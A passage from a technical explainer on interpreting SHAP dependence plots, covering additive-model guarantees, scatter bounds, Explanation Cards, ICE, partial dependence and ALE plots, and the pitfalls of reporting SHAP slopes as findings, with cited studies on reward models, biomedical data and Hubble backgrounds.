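In any additive model, the dots for a feature lie exactly on the graph of its function, shifted up or down by a constant. The difference in height between two dots is how much the prediction would change if a row's value for that feature changed from one to the other. The doctor's extrapolation from 43 to 53 would therefore be correct.

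The graph can still have any shape. Suppose an additive model adds 40,000 euros to the price of flats built before 1920, nothing for those built between 1920 and 2000, and 30,000 euros for newer ones. The dependence plot for construction year would drop by 40,000 euros at 1920 and rise by 30,000 at 2000. The plot would show these differences correctly, but a straight line fitted to it would be misleading.

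Bordt and von Luxburg prove that interventional SHAP recovers additive models however strongly the features are correlated. When they ran Kernel SHAP with its default settings on an additive model of American commuting data, the estimated SHAP values for the feature they plotted lay almost exactly on the model's own curve. Günther and colleagues got the same result on the heart data with 300 boosted trees of one split each, which form an additive model because no tree uses more than one feature.

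Conditional SHAP has this property only when the features are independent. In the earlier example, where the model is $f=x_1$ and the correlation is 0.8, the conditional SHAP value of $x_2$ is $0.4x_2$. The dependence plot for $x_2$ is then a rising straight line, although the model does not use $x_2$.

*INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) proposes testing whether to trust SHAP on a dataset by training an additive model on the same data and checking whether it matches the original model's accuracy or reproduces its predictions. The paper's theory concerns conditional SHAP, but the test is also useful for interventional plots if the analyst compares predictions. Equal accuracy is weaker evidence, because one of two equally accurate models may contain many interactions and the other none. Bordt and von Luxburg found, for instance, that nearest-neighbour classifiers contained far more interaction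 than additive models but tended to be less accurate.

### Measuring the scatter

Accurate models are rarely additive everywhere, but they may be close to it for a group of similar patients. To measure this, Günther and colleagues use the variance that remains in a feature's SHAP values once the feature's own value is fixed:

$$E_{X\sim U}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\phi_j(X)\mid X_j)\big]$$

The leftover variance for age is the variance of the SHAP values for age among patients in region $U$ who are the same age, averaged over all ages. It measures the vertical scatter on the dependence plot and is zero in an additive model.

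Suppose the model has $d$ features and the leftover variance is at most $\varepsilon$ for each of them. Let $g_j(x_j)$ be the average SHAP value of feature $j$ among rows in the region with that value. Günther and colleagues prove that the additive model $g$, which adds these averages to the mean prediction, satisfies

$$E_{X\sim U}\big[(f(X)-g(X))^2\big]\le d^2\varepsilon$$

We prove this by squaring the error $f-g$, which is the sum of the $d$ gaps between each feature's SHAP value and its average $g_j$. The square is a sum of $d^2$ products of two gaps, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, none of these products has an average above $\varepsilon$.

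The model $x_1+x_1x_2$ reaches this bound. Each feature has a leftover variance of ¼, so the bound is $2^2\times\tfrac14=1$. The additive model $g=x_1$ omits the product $x_1x_2$, whose mean square is also 1.

With more features, the bound is usually loose because the gaps partly cancel. If ten features each have SHAP values that scatter with a standard deviation of 0.05, the bound allows a typical error of 0.5. If the gaps were uncorrelated, the error would be only 0.16. The difference matters for the heart model, which classified one patient as sick with a score of 0.565. Günther and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by computing the error of $g$ directly.

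They also prove, in the other direction, that if some additive model stays within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ for every combination of values that interventional SHAP can create, each leftover variance is at most $4\varepsilon^2$. So if a feature's SHAP values scatter with a standard deviation of 0.2, every additive model must differ from $f$ by at least 0.1 on at least one of those combinations.

Low scatter on one plot does not make that plot reliable. Among the rows with $x_2=-1.5$, the dots for $x_1$ form a perfect rising line while the prediction falls. All the scatter is in the plot for $x_2$, so the bound needs a limit on the scatter for every feature.

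When features are strongly correlated, the plots can mislead even if all of them show little scatter. One example is $f=x_1x_2$, where the features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.99. The leftover variance is about 0.005 for both features, and $g$ reproduces about 99.98% of the variance in the predictions. The dots for $x_1$ form a narrow U, with the same average height at −1 and 1. Yet changing $x_1$ from 1 to −1 in the row (1, 1) lowers the prediction from 1 to −1. A good additive fit on real rows does not limit what the model predicts for rows like (−1, 1), because such rows almost never occur in this data.

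### Explanation Cards

Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides a SHAP explanation should attach an Explanation Card, which combines extra checks with plain instructions for reading the result. They build the card for a patient in five steps:

1. Find the 50 patients most similar to this one. The ranges of their features define the local region.
2. Plot these patients' SHAP values for a feature, such as age, against the feature itself.
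3. Fit a curve to the dots, using a random forest of shallow trees.
4. For each of the patients, vary age over the region's range with everything else fixed, and record the predictions. Shift the resulting curve up or down so that it passes through that patient's dot.
5. At each age, mark the highest and the lowest of the shifted curves with dotted lines.

For patient $i$ and age $t$, the shifted curve is

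$$c_i(t)=f(t,\text{other features of }i)-f(x^{(i)})+\phi_{\text{age}}^{(i)}$$

The dotted lines form an envelope around the actual changes in the prediction. If the envelope is narrow, the fitted curve is a fair guide to how the score changes with age. In the published example the envelope is narrow, and according to the card, the SHAP values "roughly reflect" the effect of age on the prediction. For the patient whose score falls with age, the envelope is too wide for the plot to be read this way.

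In the rows with $x_2=-1.5$, for example, the dots rise from −0.25 to 0.25 as $x_1$ runs from −1 to 1, while each shifted curve falls by 1. The envelope runs from −0.25 to 1.25 at the left edge and from −1.25 to 0.25 at the right edge, so it is 1.5 wide throughout, three times the rise of the dots. A reader would correctly distrust the plot, but might not realise that the prediction falls in every row, because rising lines would also fit inside the envelope. Drawing the individual curves would make the fall obvious and would require no further predictions.

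The local region can also be large. In the published example, it covers men aged 29 to 62 with cholesterol between 157 and 325 mg/dl. Günther and colleagues suggest that methods for finding regions without interactions, such as the one in the *Effector* package, could help choose the region.

The envelope covers only the 50 patients used to draw it, so another patient's score in the region could change by more. Some of the changes are also unrealistic, because the calculation raises every patient's age to 62 without lowering their maximum heart rate, which is as high as 202 in this region. Günther and colleagues set no envelope width at which a provider should reject the plot for a card, so the provider has to decide.

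They have not yet tested whether cards prevent misreadings, and they acknowledge that the SHAP card is more technical than a similar one they designed for loan applicants. They mainly want to make providers, not readers, responsible for stating which conclusions are valid. They argue that cards could help providers meet the transparency requirements in Article 13 of the EU AI Act, which apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027.

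### Plots that vary the feature

Several older plots show directly what happens to predictions when a feature changes. The table compares their slopes for $x_1$ in the model $x_1+x_1x_2$, for a row with $x_2=-1.5$. The prediction for this row falls by 0.5 for each unit increase in $x_1$.

| Plot | Height of the plot at each value of $x_1$ | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP dependence | SHAP value of $x_1$ | 0.25 |
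| Individual conditional expectation (ICE) | Prediction for this row with $x_1$ set to that value | −0.5 |
| Partial dependence | Average prediction with $x_1$ set to that value in every row | 1 |
| Accumulated local effects (ALE) | Running total of average small changes up to that value | 1 |

#### Individual conditional expectation

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced ICE plots, which have one curve for each row. In an additive model the curves are parallel, so curves that cross or spread apart reveal interactions.

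They applied the method to 156 patients from a trial that compared cognitive therapy with the antidepressant paroxetine. On average, their model predicted no difference between the treatments, but the ICE curves showed differences of up to 3 points in either direction on a standard depression scale. The model generally predicted better results with therapy for married patients and with paroxetine for unmarried ones.

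ICE plots can also show detail that is hard to see in SHAP plots. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) compares the two on the Friedman function, a standard test problem in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact. Both plots show the interaction, but the SHAP plot does not make clear that the effects are nearly flat when both features are small.

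The main weakness of ICE is that most of each curve describes rows that do not exist. In a neural network trained on about 5,000 white wines, the predicted quality of many low-alcohol wines fell and then rose as pH increased. Goldstein and colleagues found no low-alcohol wines in the data at the pH values where predicted quality rose, so that part of the curve was extrapolation. They recommend marking each row's actual value on its curve.

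*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that differences between curves may also come from noise or overfitting. This doesn't matter for learning what the model does, but it does for finding real differences between patients. For that purpose, Goldstein and colleagues propose hiding the real plot among 19 others made from simulated data without the interaction. If a viewer can pick it out, the interaction is significant at the 5% level. The real plot was easy to identify for the depression trial, but much less so for the wines.

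#### Partial dependence

A partial dependence plot is the average of the ICE curves. Its height is also the interventional coalition value $v(S)$ when $S$ contains only the plotted feature. In the example this average is $x_1$, which hides the 16% of rows in which the prediction falls. The average can be flat even when the feature has a strong effect in every row. Goldstein and colleagues simulated an outcome that rose by 5 per unit of a feature in half of the rows and fell by 5 in the other half, and the partial dependence plot showed almost no relationship.

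Correlated features are a further problem, because the average includes predictions for unrealistic rows. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) trained a regression tree on 200 points close to the line $x_2=x_1$, where the true outcome was $x_1+x_2^2$. At low values of $x_1$, the partial dependence curve was much too high because it included predictions for rows with low $x_1$ and high $x_2$, where the tree had no training data.

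#### Accumulated local effects

Apley developed ALE to avoid this extrapolation. The method divides the range of feature $j$ into intervals with edges $z_0,z_1,\dots,z_K$. For each row in an interval, it computes the difference between the predictions at the upper and lower edges, with the row's other features unchanged. It then averages these differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right:

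$$\widehat{\text{ALE}}_j(x)=\sum_{k:\,z_{k-1}<x}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\text{ in interval }k}\big[f(z_k,x^{(i)}_{\setminus j})-f(z_{k-1},x^{(i)}_{\setminus j})\big]$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of rows in interval $k$, and $x^{(i)}_{\setminus j}$ is the other features of row $i$. A final step subtracts a constant so that the curve averages zero. Since each row moves only within its own interval, the combinations of feature values stay close to real ones. In 50 repetitions of a similar experiment with neural networks, the ALE curves were close to the true effects every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. ALE also requires only two predictions per row, compared with 50 for a partial dependence plot at 50 values. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends ALE for correlated inputs.

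ALE still gives an average, and its shape can be hard to interpret when features both interact and correlate. For $f=x_1x_2$ with standard normal features and correlation $\rho$, Apley derives an ALE curve of $\rho(x_1^2-1)$, which is a U if $\rho$ is positive. Partial dependence is zero everywhere. Each row's ICE curve is a straight line with slope $x_2$, so no single row's prediction would follow the U as its $x_1$ increased. The U appears because rows with high $x_1$ tend to have positive $x_2$, and rows with low $x_1$ tend to have negative $x_2$. The dots on a SHAP dependence plot follow the same U on average, at exactly half the height. Apley warns against interpreting any such single-feature curve on its own when interactions are strong.

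ALE also needs more data than partial dependence, because each step uses only the rows in one interval. With 1,000 rows and 50 intervals, each average comes from 20 rows, and the errors accumulate along the curve. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, confirmed in simulations that ALE is particularly sensitive to sample size. They also found that computing the curves on training data instead of held-out data added negligible bias, and that the larger number of training rows usually mattered more.

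## When SHAP slopes are reported as findings

Researchers often use a SHAP plot to report a trend, such as "larger flats sell for more". This can take as many as three inferences. They first infer that the model's predictions rise with floor area from the fact that the SHAP values do, which can be wrong when features interact. They may then infer from the predictions that larger flats in the data sold for more. The third inference is causal, that extending a flat would raise its price.

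Many published papers use explanations of a model to draw conclusions about the data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 papers in business research that used SHAP or LIME, which fits a small linear model to the predictions for altered copies of one row. About 75% of the papers read a direction from the explanations, and 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data. In leading journals, 16.1% treated them as such evidence.

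The plots behind such claims are often coarse. Kim, Lee and Seo (2024), in *CLE-SH*, examined 33 biomedical papers from one week of April 2024. Of these, 84.8% included a SHAP summary plot, but only 18.2% included a dependence plot.

### Slopes and correlations of SHAP values

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) reduces each dependence plot to two numbers. The paper studies reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. Developers train these models on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use the scores to train chatbots.

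The researchers trained a reward model 25 times on different parts of a dataset, leaving each pair of answers out of five runs. They measured memorisation as the difference between how strongly the model favoured the person's choice when the pair was in its training data and when it was not. They did this for two datasets, PRISM with 57,900 pairs and Community with 137,000.

Next, they trained small three-layer neural networks to predict the score on seen pairs, the score on unseen pairs and the difference between them. The inputs included the differences between the chosen and rejected answers on 84 annotations, such as length and politeness, as well as data about the users and, in PRISM, about which chatbot wrote each answer. They reserved 1,000 pairs as background rows for SHAP and explained the rest. They call the SHAP values conditional, although filling in features from a reserved set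 of rows is the usual procedure for interventional SHAP.

For each feature, they report the correlation $r_j$ between the feature and its SHAP values, and a slope $\beta_j$:

$$r_j=\operatorname{corr}(x_j,\phi_j),\qquad \beta_j=r_j\,\frac{\operatorname{sd}(\phi_j)}{\operatorname{sd}(x_j)}$$

They describe the slope as the expected rise in the SHAP value for a one-unit increase in the feature, and compare it to the coefficient of a simple linear regression. The formula above follows that description. Their printed formula has the regressor's prediction in place of the feature, which would give a slope of 1 for every feature in an additive model with independent features. But the slopes in their tables have the same signs as the correlations, so they evidently calculated the slopes as described.

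For a linear model under interventional SHAP, the slope of a feature's SHAP values against its values equals the model's coefficient, and their correlation is 1 or −1, however strongly the features are correlated. If the features are independent, the slope equals the feature's coefficient in a linear regression of the predictions on the features, even when the model has curved effects and interactions, because the interactions cancel on average.

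With conditional SHAP, the slope of a feature's SHAP values can differ from its coefficient even in a linear model. In the earlier example, where $f=x_1$ and the two features have a correlation of 0.8, the slope is 0.68 instead of 1 for $x_1$, and 0.4 instead of 0 for the unused $x_2$.

Results from the reward-model study show how much the two numbers can leave out:

| Feature | Dataset and score | Correlation | Slope | Global importance |
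|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin by which the user preferred the chosen answer | PRISM, unseen pairs | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Variety of words | PRISM, unseen pairs | −0.99 | −0.52 | 0.06 |
| User follows a folk religion | PRISM, seen pairs | −0.99 | −0.18 | 0.00 |
| Number of tokens (words or parts of words) | Community, seen pairs | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Verhoeven and colleagues report that the preference margin's SHAP values for unseen pairs stay close to zero except at extreme margins, although its correlation of 0.96 suggests a steady rise. A feature that hardly matters can also have a high correlation. For example, only 0.46% of the pairs came from users with a folk religion, and that feature's importance rounds to zero.

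A SHAP slope depends on the feature's units. Variety is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, so two answers can never differ by a full unit. The number of distinct words has a slope of 0.04, and the slope of variety is thirteen times as steep, but the number of distinct words has a much higher importance, 0.16. A high correlation between a feature and its SHAP values also doesn't mean that the prediction rises with the feature in every row. In the model $x_1+x_1x_2$ from the previous section, this correlation is 0.89 for $x_1$, although the prediction falls as $x_1$ increases in 16% of rows.

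A regressor can use a feature even when the correlation is near zero. In Community, for example, the number of tokens was as important for seen pairs as the number of sentences, which had a correlation of −0.70. A low correlation can result from an interaction that changes direction or from a curve that falls and then rises. The researchers found such a curve for emotional tone, where the reward models tended to do better when the two answers differed greatly in either direction.

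They also compare a feature's average SHAP value when only the chosen answer has it with its average when only the rejected answer has it. The gap was largest for compliance with the user's request. They interpret this gap as the effect of switching the two answers with everything else held equal. But the two averages come from different pairs, and switching the answers in a pair would reverse every difference between those answers, not just the difference in compliance.

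Correlation can also determine which features readers notice. In *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds*, Clark, Avila and colleagues (2026) studied unwanted background signal in far-ultraviolet observations by the Hubble Space Telescope. They ordered the rows of their beeswarm plots by Kendall's tau, a measure of how consistently the SHAP value rises or falls with the feature. They warn that features near the top may have only small effects, and write that those near the bottom are more likely to have poorly constrained or spurious effects. But one of their dependence plots shows a U-shaped relation with the strength of the Earth's magnetic field, and such a relation has a low tau even if the model has learnt it precisely.

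### Fitting curves to the dots

A curve can describe a dependence plot better than a single slope. The Python package CLE-SH fits a straight line, a quadratic curve and a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve with flat ends) to the SHAP values of each continuous feature. It then picks the fit with the smallest typical error among those whose main coefficient is statistically significant, and describes the pattern in a sentence.

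Kim, Lee and Seo tested it on boosted-tree classifiers for five biomedical datasets. The table shows how often the package chose each curve for the features it had selected as important.

| Condition | Samples | Linear | Quadratic | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolic syndrome | 2,009 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Breast cancer | 198 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Heart failure | 299 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1,151 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
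| Inflammatory bowel disease | 1,569 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | | 3 | 9 | 39 |

They conclude that the relationship between features and SHAP values is usually non-linear. That is probably true of these models, but the selection rule favours more flexible curves. A straight line is a special case of a quadratic, so a fitted line can never have a smaller error than a fitted quadratic on the same points. The line can be chosen over the quadratic only if the quadratic fails the significance test. A sigmoid has one more parameter than a quadratic and can also approximate a straight line. Comparing the errors on rows left out of the fit would be fairer.

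A tree model's predictions stay constant beyond its last split, so many of its dependence plots have flat ends. The 39 sigmoids are therefore weak evidence that disease risk itself levels off at high and low values.

The significance tests apply to the SHAP values, not the disease. A small p-value means the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance in which rows the analyst explained. With 10,000 rows, even a correlation of 0.02 is significant at the 5% level. Kim, Lee and Seo warn that large datasets can make negligible effects statistically significant, and intend the package for early exploration, not final confirmation.

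### What scatter can mean

Clark and colleagues advise a high degree of caution about any trend in a dependence plot with considerable scatter. In their view, the scatter shows that the model does not have a stable grasp of the relationship. That is one possible cause, but there are others, and two simple checks help to tell them apart:

| Cause of the scatter | Rerun SHAP with a new random seed | Retrain the model on resampled data |
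|---|---|---|
| Interaction that the data supports | Dots stay in place | Pattern remains |
| Noise from sampling coalitions | Dots move | Scatter remains, but dots move |
| Unstable fit | Dots stay in place | Pattern changes |

The rerun has to use the same model and background rows. With exact interventional SHAP values, all the scatter comes from interactions in the model. An unstable fit also produces this scatter, because the model has learnt interactions from chance patterns in a few rows.

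The metabolic syndrome data probably contains a real interaction between waist circumference and sex. The SHAP values for waist circumference form three levels, which a single sigmoid fits poorly. When Kim, Lee and Seo separated the patients by sex, they found two different sigmoids. Common medical definitions of the syndrome use different waist thresholds for men and women, so the scatter in the SHAP values is informative here.

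CLE-SH looks for only one interaction partner per feature, and it splits a continuous partner at its average. For the model $x_1+x_1x_2$, this would produce two rising lines, with slopes of 1.4 for high $x_2$ and 0.6 for low $x_2$. But in about a third of the rows with low $x_2$, the prediction falls as $x_1$ rises. Some scatter in the package's test plots may also come from pooling SHAP values across five-fold cross-validation, which uses a different model to compute the values for each fifth of the rows.

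The Hubble plots include a shaded band that covers 90% of the SHAP values around each feature value. The band shows how SHAP values vary between observations, not how uncertain the relationship is, but Clark and colleagues treat any line that fits inside it as a plausible relationship. In the model $x_1+x_1x_2$ with normally distributed features, the band at $x_1=2$ would run from 0.36 to 3.64, even though the model is known exactly.

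A narrow band can be misleading too. An additive model that has fitted random noise has no scatter at all in its dependence plots.

### From the model to the data

Wang and colleagues tested how well explanations recover relationships known in advance. They simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 rows, varying the number of features, the correlations between them, and the numbers of squared terms and interactions. For each dataset, they trained several kinds of classifier on 80% of the rows and kept the best one.

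Their measure of direction changes one feature of a row by an amount $\delta$ and leaves the other features alone. It then checks whether the feature's SHAP value and the true outcome move the same way:

$$\operatorname{sign}\big[\phi_j(x^{+\delta})-\phi_j(x)\big]=\operatorname{sign}\big[G(x^{+\delta})-G(x)\big]$$

Here $x^{+\delta}$ is the changed row and $G$ is the process that generated the outcomes. A feature's score is the share of agreements over many rows and changes, with a separate rule for cases where the true outcome hardly moves. The researchers average this score over the five most important features.

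The measure of strength is the rank correlation between the trained model's global SHAP importances and those of the true process. A perfect model would always score 1, so the measure tests only the step from model to data.

The direction score also includes errors made in inferring the model's behaviour from the SHAP plot. If the true process were $x_1+x_1x_2$ and the model had learnt it perfectly, the SHAP value of $x_1$ would still move the wrong way in 14% of rows. The score does not measure agreement on the size of an effect, so a SHAP value that rises more slowly than the outcome still counts as full agreement.

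On average, both SHAP and LIME scored well, and SHAP recovered directions better than LIME. But on some datasets, SHAP's strength score fell to about 0.5, as did LIME's direction score, which is close to guessing for direction.

The researchers trained further models with test accuracies between 70% and 90%, and each gain of five percentage points raised SHAP's direction score by 0.104 on average. But even the ten best models for each dataset, whose accuracies were within three percentage points of one another, could rank features very differently. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. The researchers call this the Rashomon effect, in which many equally accurate models can use the features differently. Correlated features made the problem worse.

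Wang and colleagues propose using agreement between such models as a warning sign. For each dataset, they averaged the rank correlations between the models' importance rankings and measured how often the models made the same predictions. The table shows how these two measures correlate with the scores across datasets.

| Method | Kind of agreement | Correlation with direction score | Correlation with strength score |
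|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Importance rankings | 0.326 | 0.792 |
| SHAP | Predictions | 0.344 | 0.088 |
| LIME | Importance rankings | 0.217 | 0.695 |
| LIME | Predictions | 0.131 | 0.023 |

For SHAP, agreement on rankings accounts for about 63% of the variation in the strength score but only 11% of the variation in the direction score. It is a useful check on a ranking, but a poor check on a trend because global importance has no sign. An analyst who wants to report a trend could instead compare the ICE curves of several equally accurate models. Even if the curves all agreed, that would not prove the trend, because the models may share an error from their common training data.

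The researchers also averaged the SHAP values of the ten models. This improved the direction scores modestly but did not remove the worst failures.

In the reward-model study, the "data" are the memorisation scores, which the regressors only partly reproduce. For the difference between seen and unseen pairs, their R² was 0.39 on PRISM and 0.33 on Community. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that noise may explain some of the missing variance, since they left each pair out of only five training runs. Even so, a slope for this score describes a regressor that misses more than 60% of the variance. Verhoeven and colleagues also repeated the PRISM analysis with a reward model three times as large and found nearly the same relative importance for groups of features. This result supports the broad ranking of those groups but doesn't validate the individual slopes.

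Clark and colleagues note that SHAP finds causal relationships in the model, and that applying these to the observations assumes the model fully explains the observations. They trained a separate random forest for each of eight filters and prisms, using 8,640 exposures and 23 features in total, such as the detector's temperature and the Sun's position. Each SHAP calculation used 250 background rows, and adding more did not make the results more reliable. Compared with always predicting the median background, the models typically reduced the error by 74% to 97%.

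Known physics provided a further check. For several filters, the SHAP values rise sharply when the Sun's altitude passes 0°, which is when it rises above the horizon. Sunlight makes the upper atmosphere glow at the wavelengths these filters detect. The model was not given the meaning of 0°, so the match is good evidence that this pattern exists in the observations.

### From the data to a cause

A model that describes the data correctly can still mislead readers about what a change would do. In the Community data, having at most a secondary education had a slope of −0.82 for the score on unseen pairs and 0.34 for memorisation. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English proficiency or the topics they discussed. But almost all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave, which was designed to include more people with less education. The slopes may therefore reflect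 how the dataset was collected, rather than less educated users having preferences that are harder to learn. The researchers call their results associations and say that causal claims would require controlled changes to the reward models' internal representations.

The Hubble study has a similar problem with orbital height. For several filters, the model predicts a higher background when the telescope is higher, which the researchers did not expect. Height is very closely correlated with date, so the model cannot easily separate the effect of height from other changes over the 23 years. Clark and colleagues offer a geometric explanation: at a given angle from the Earth's edge, the view from a higher orbit passes through more atmosphere. The SHAP values cannot show which explanation is right. The model also predicts a higher background when there are fewer sunspots, and the researchers do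 not know why. They recommend no change to observing plans because of either pattern.

They do give advice based on temperature, and suggest avoiding the two most affected filters after about two hours of continuous operation, when the detector typically reaches 25 °C. With one filter, a detector at 27 °C instead of 22 °C at the end of an exposure adds about 25% of the median background. The causal claim about temperature is much stronger because earlier measurements had already shown that a warmer detector registers more false signals. The plot may even understate the effect, because the temperature at the start of the exposure is a separate feature with a similar influence, and a warm detector usually has high values for both.

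The simulations by Wang and colleagues do not test this last step. Every simulated outcome was generated from the recorded features, which ruled out hidden factors that influence both a feature and the outcome. Real business data may contain such factors, so a high direction score in the simulations is not evidence that SHAP can identify causes in such data.

They mainly recommend using SHAP to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. They cite Zhang and Luo (2023), who used SHAP to find features that might affect whether restaurants survive and then estimated their effects with causal forests, a machine-learning method for estimating the effect of a change. Such estimates still depend on the data including the important common causes. Senoner and colleagues (2022) used SHAP to link production settings in semiconductor manufacturing to quality, and then tested these hypotheses in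 practice.
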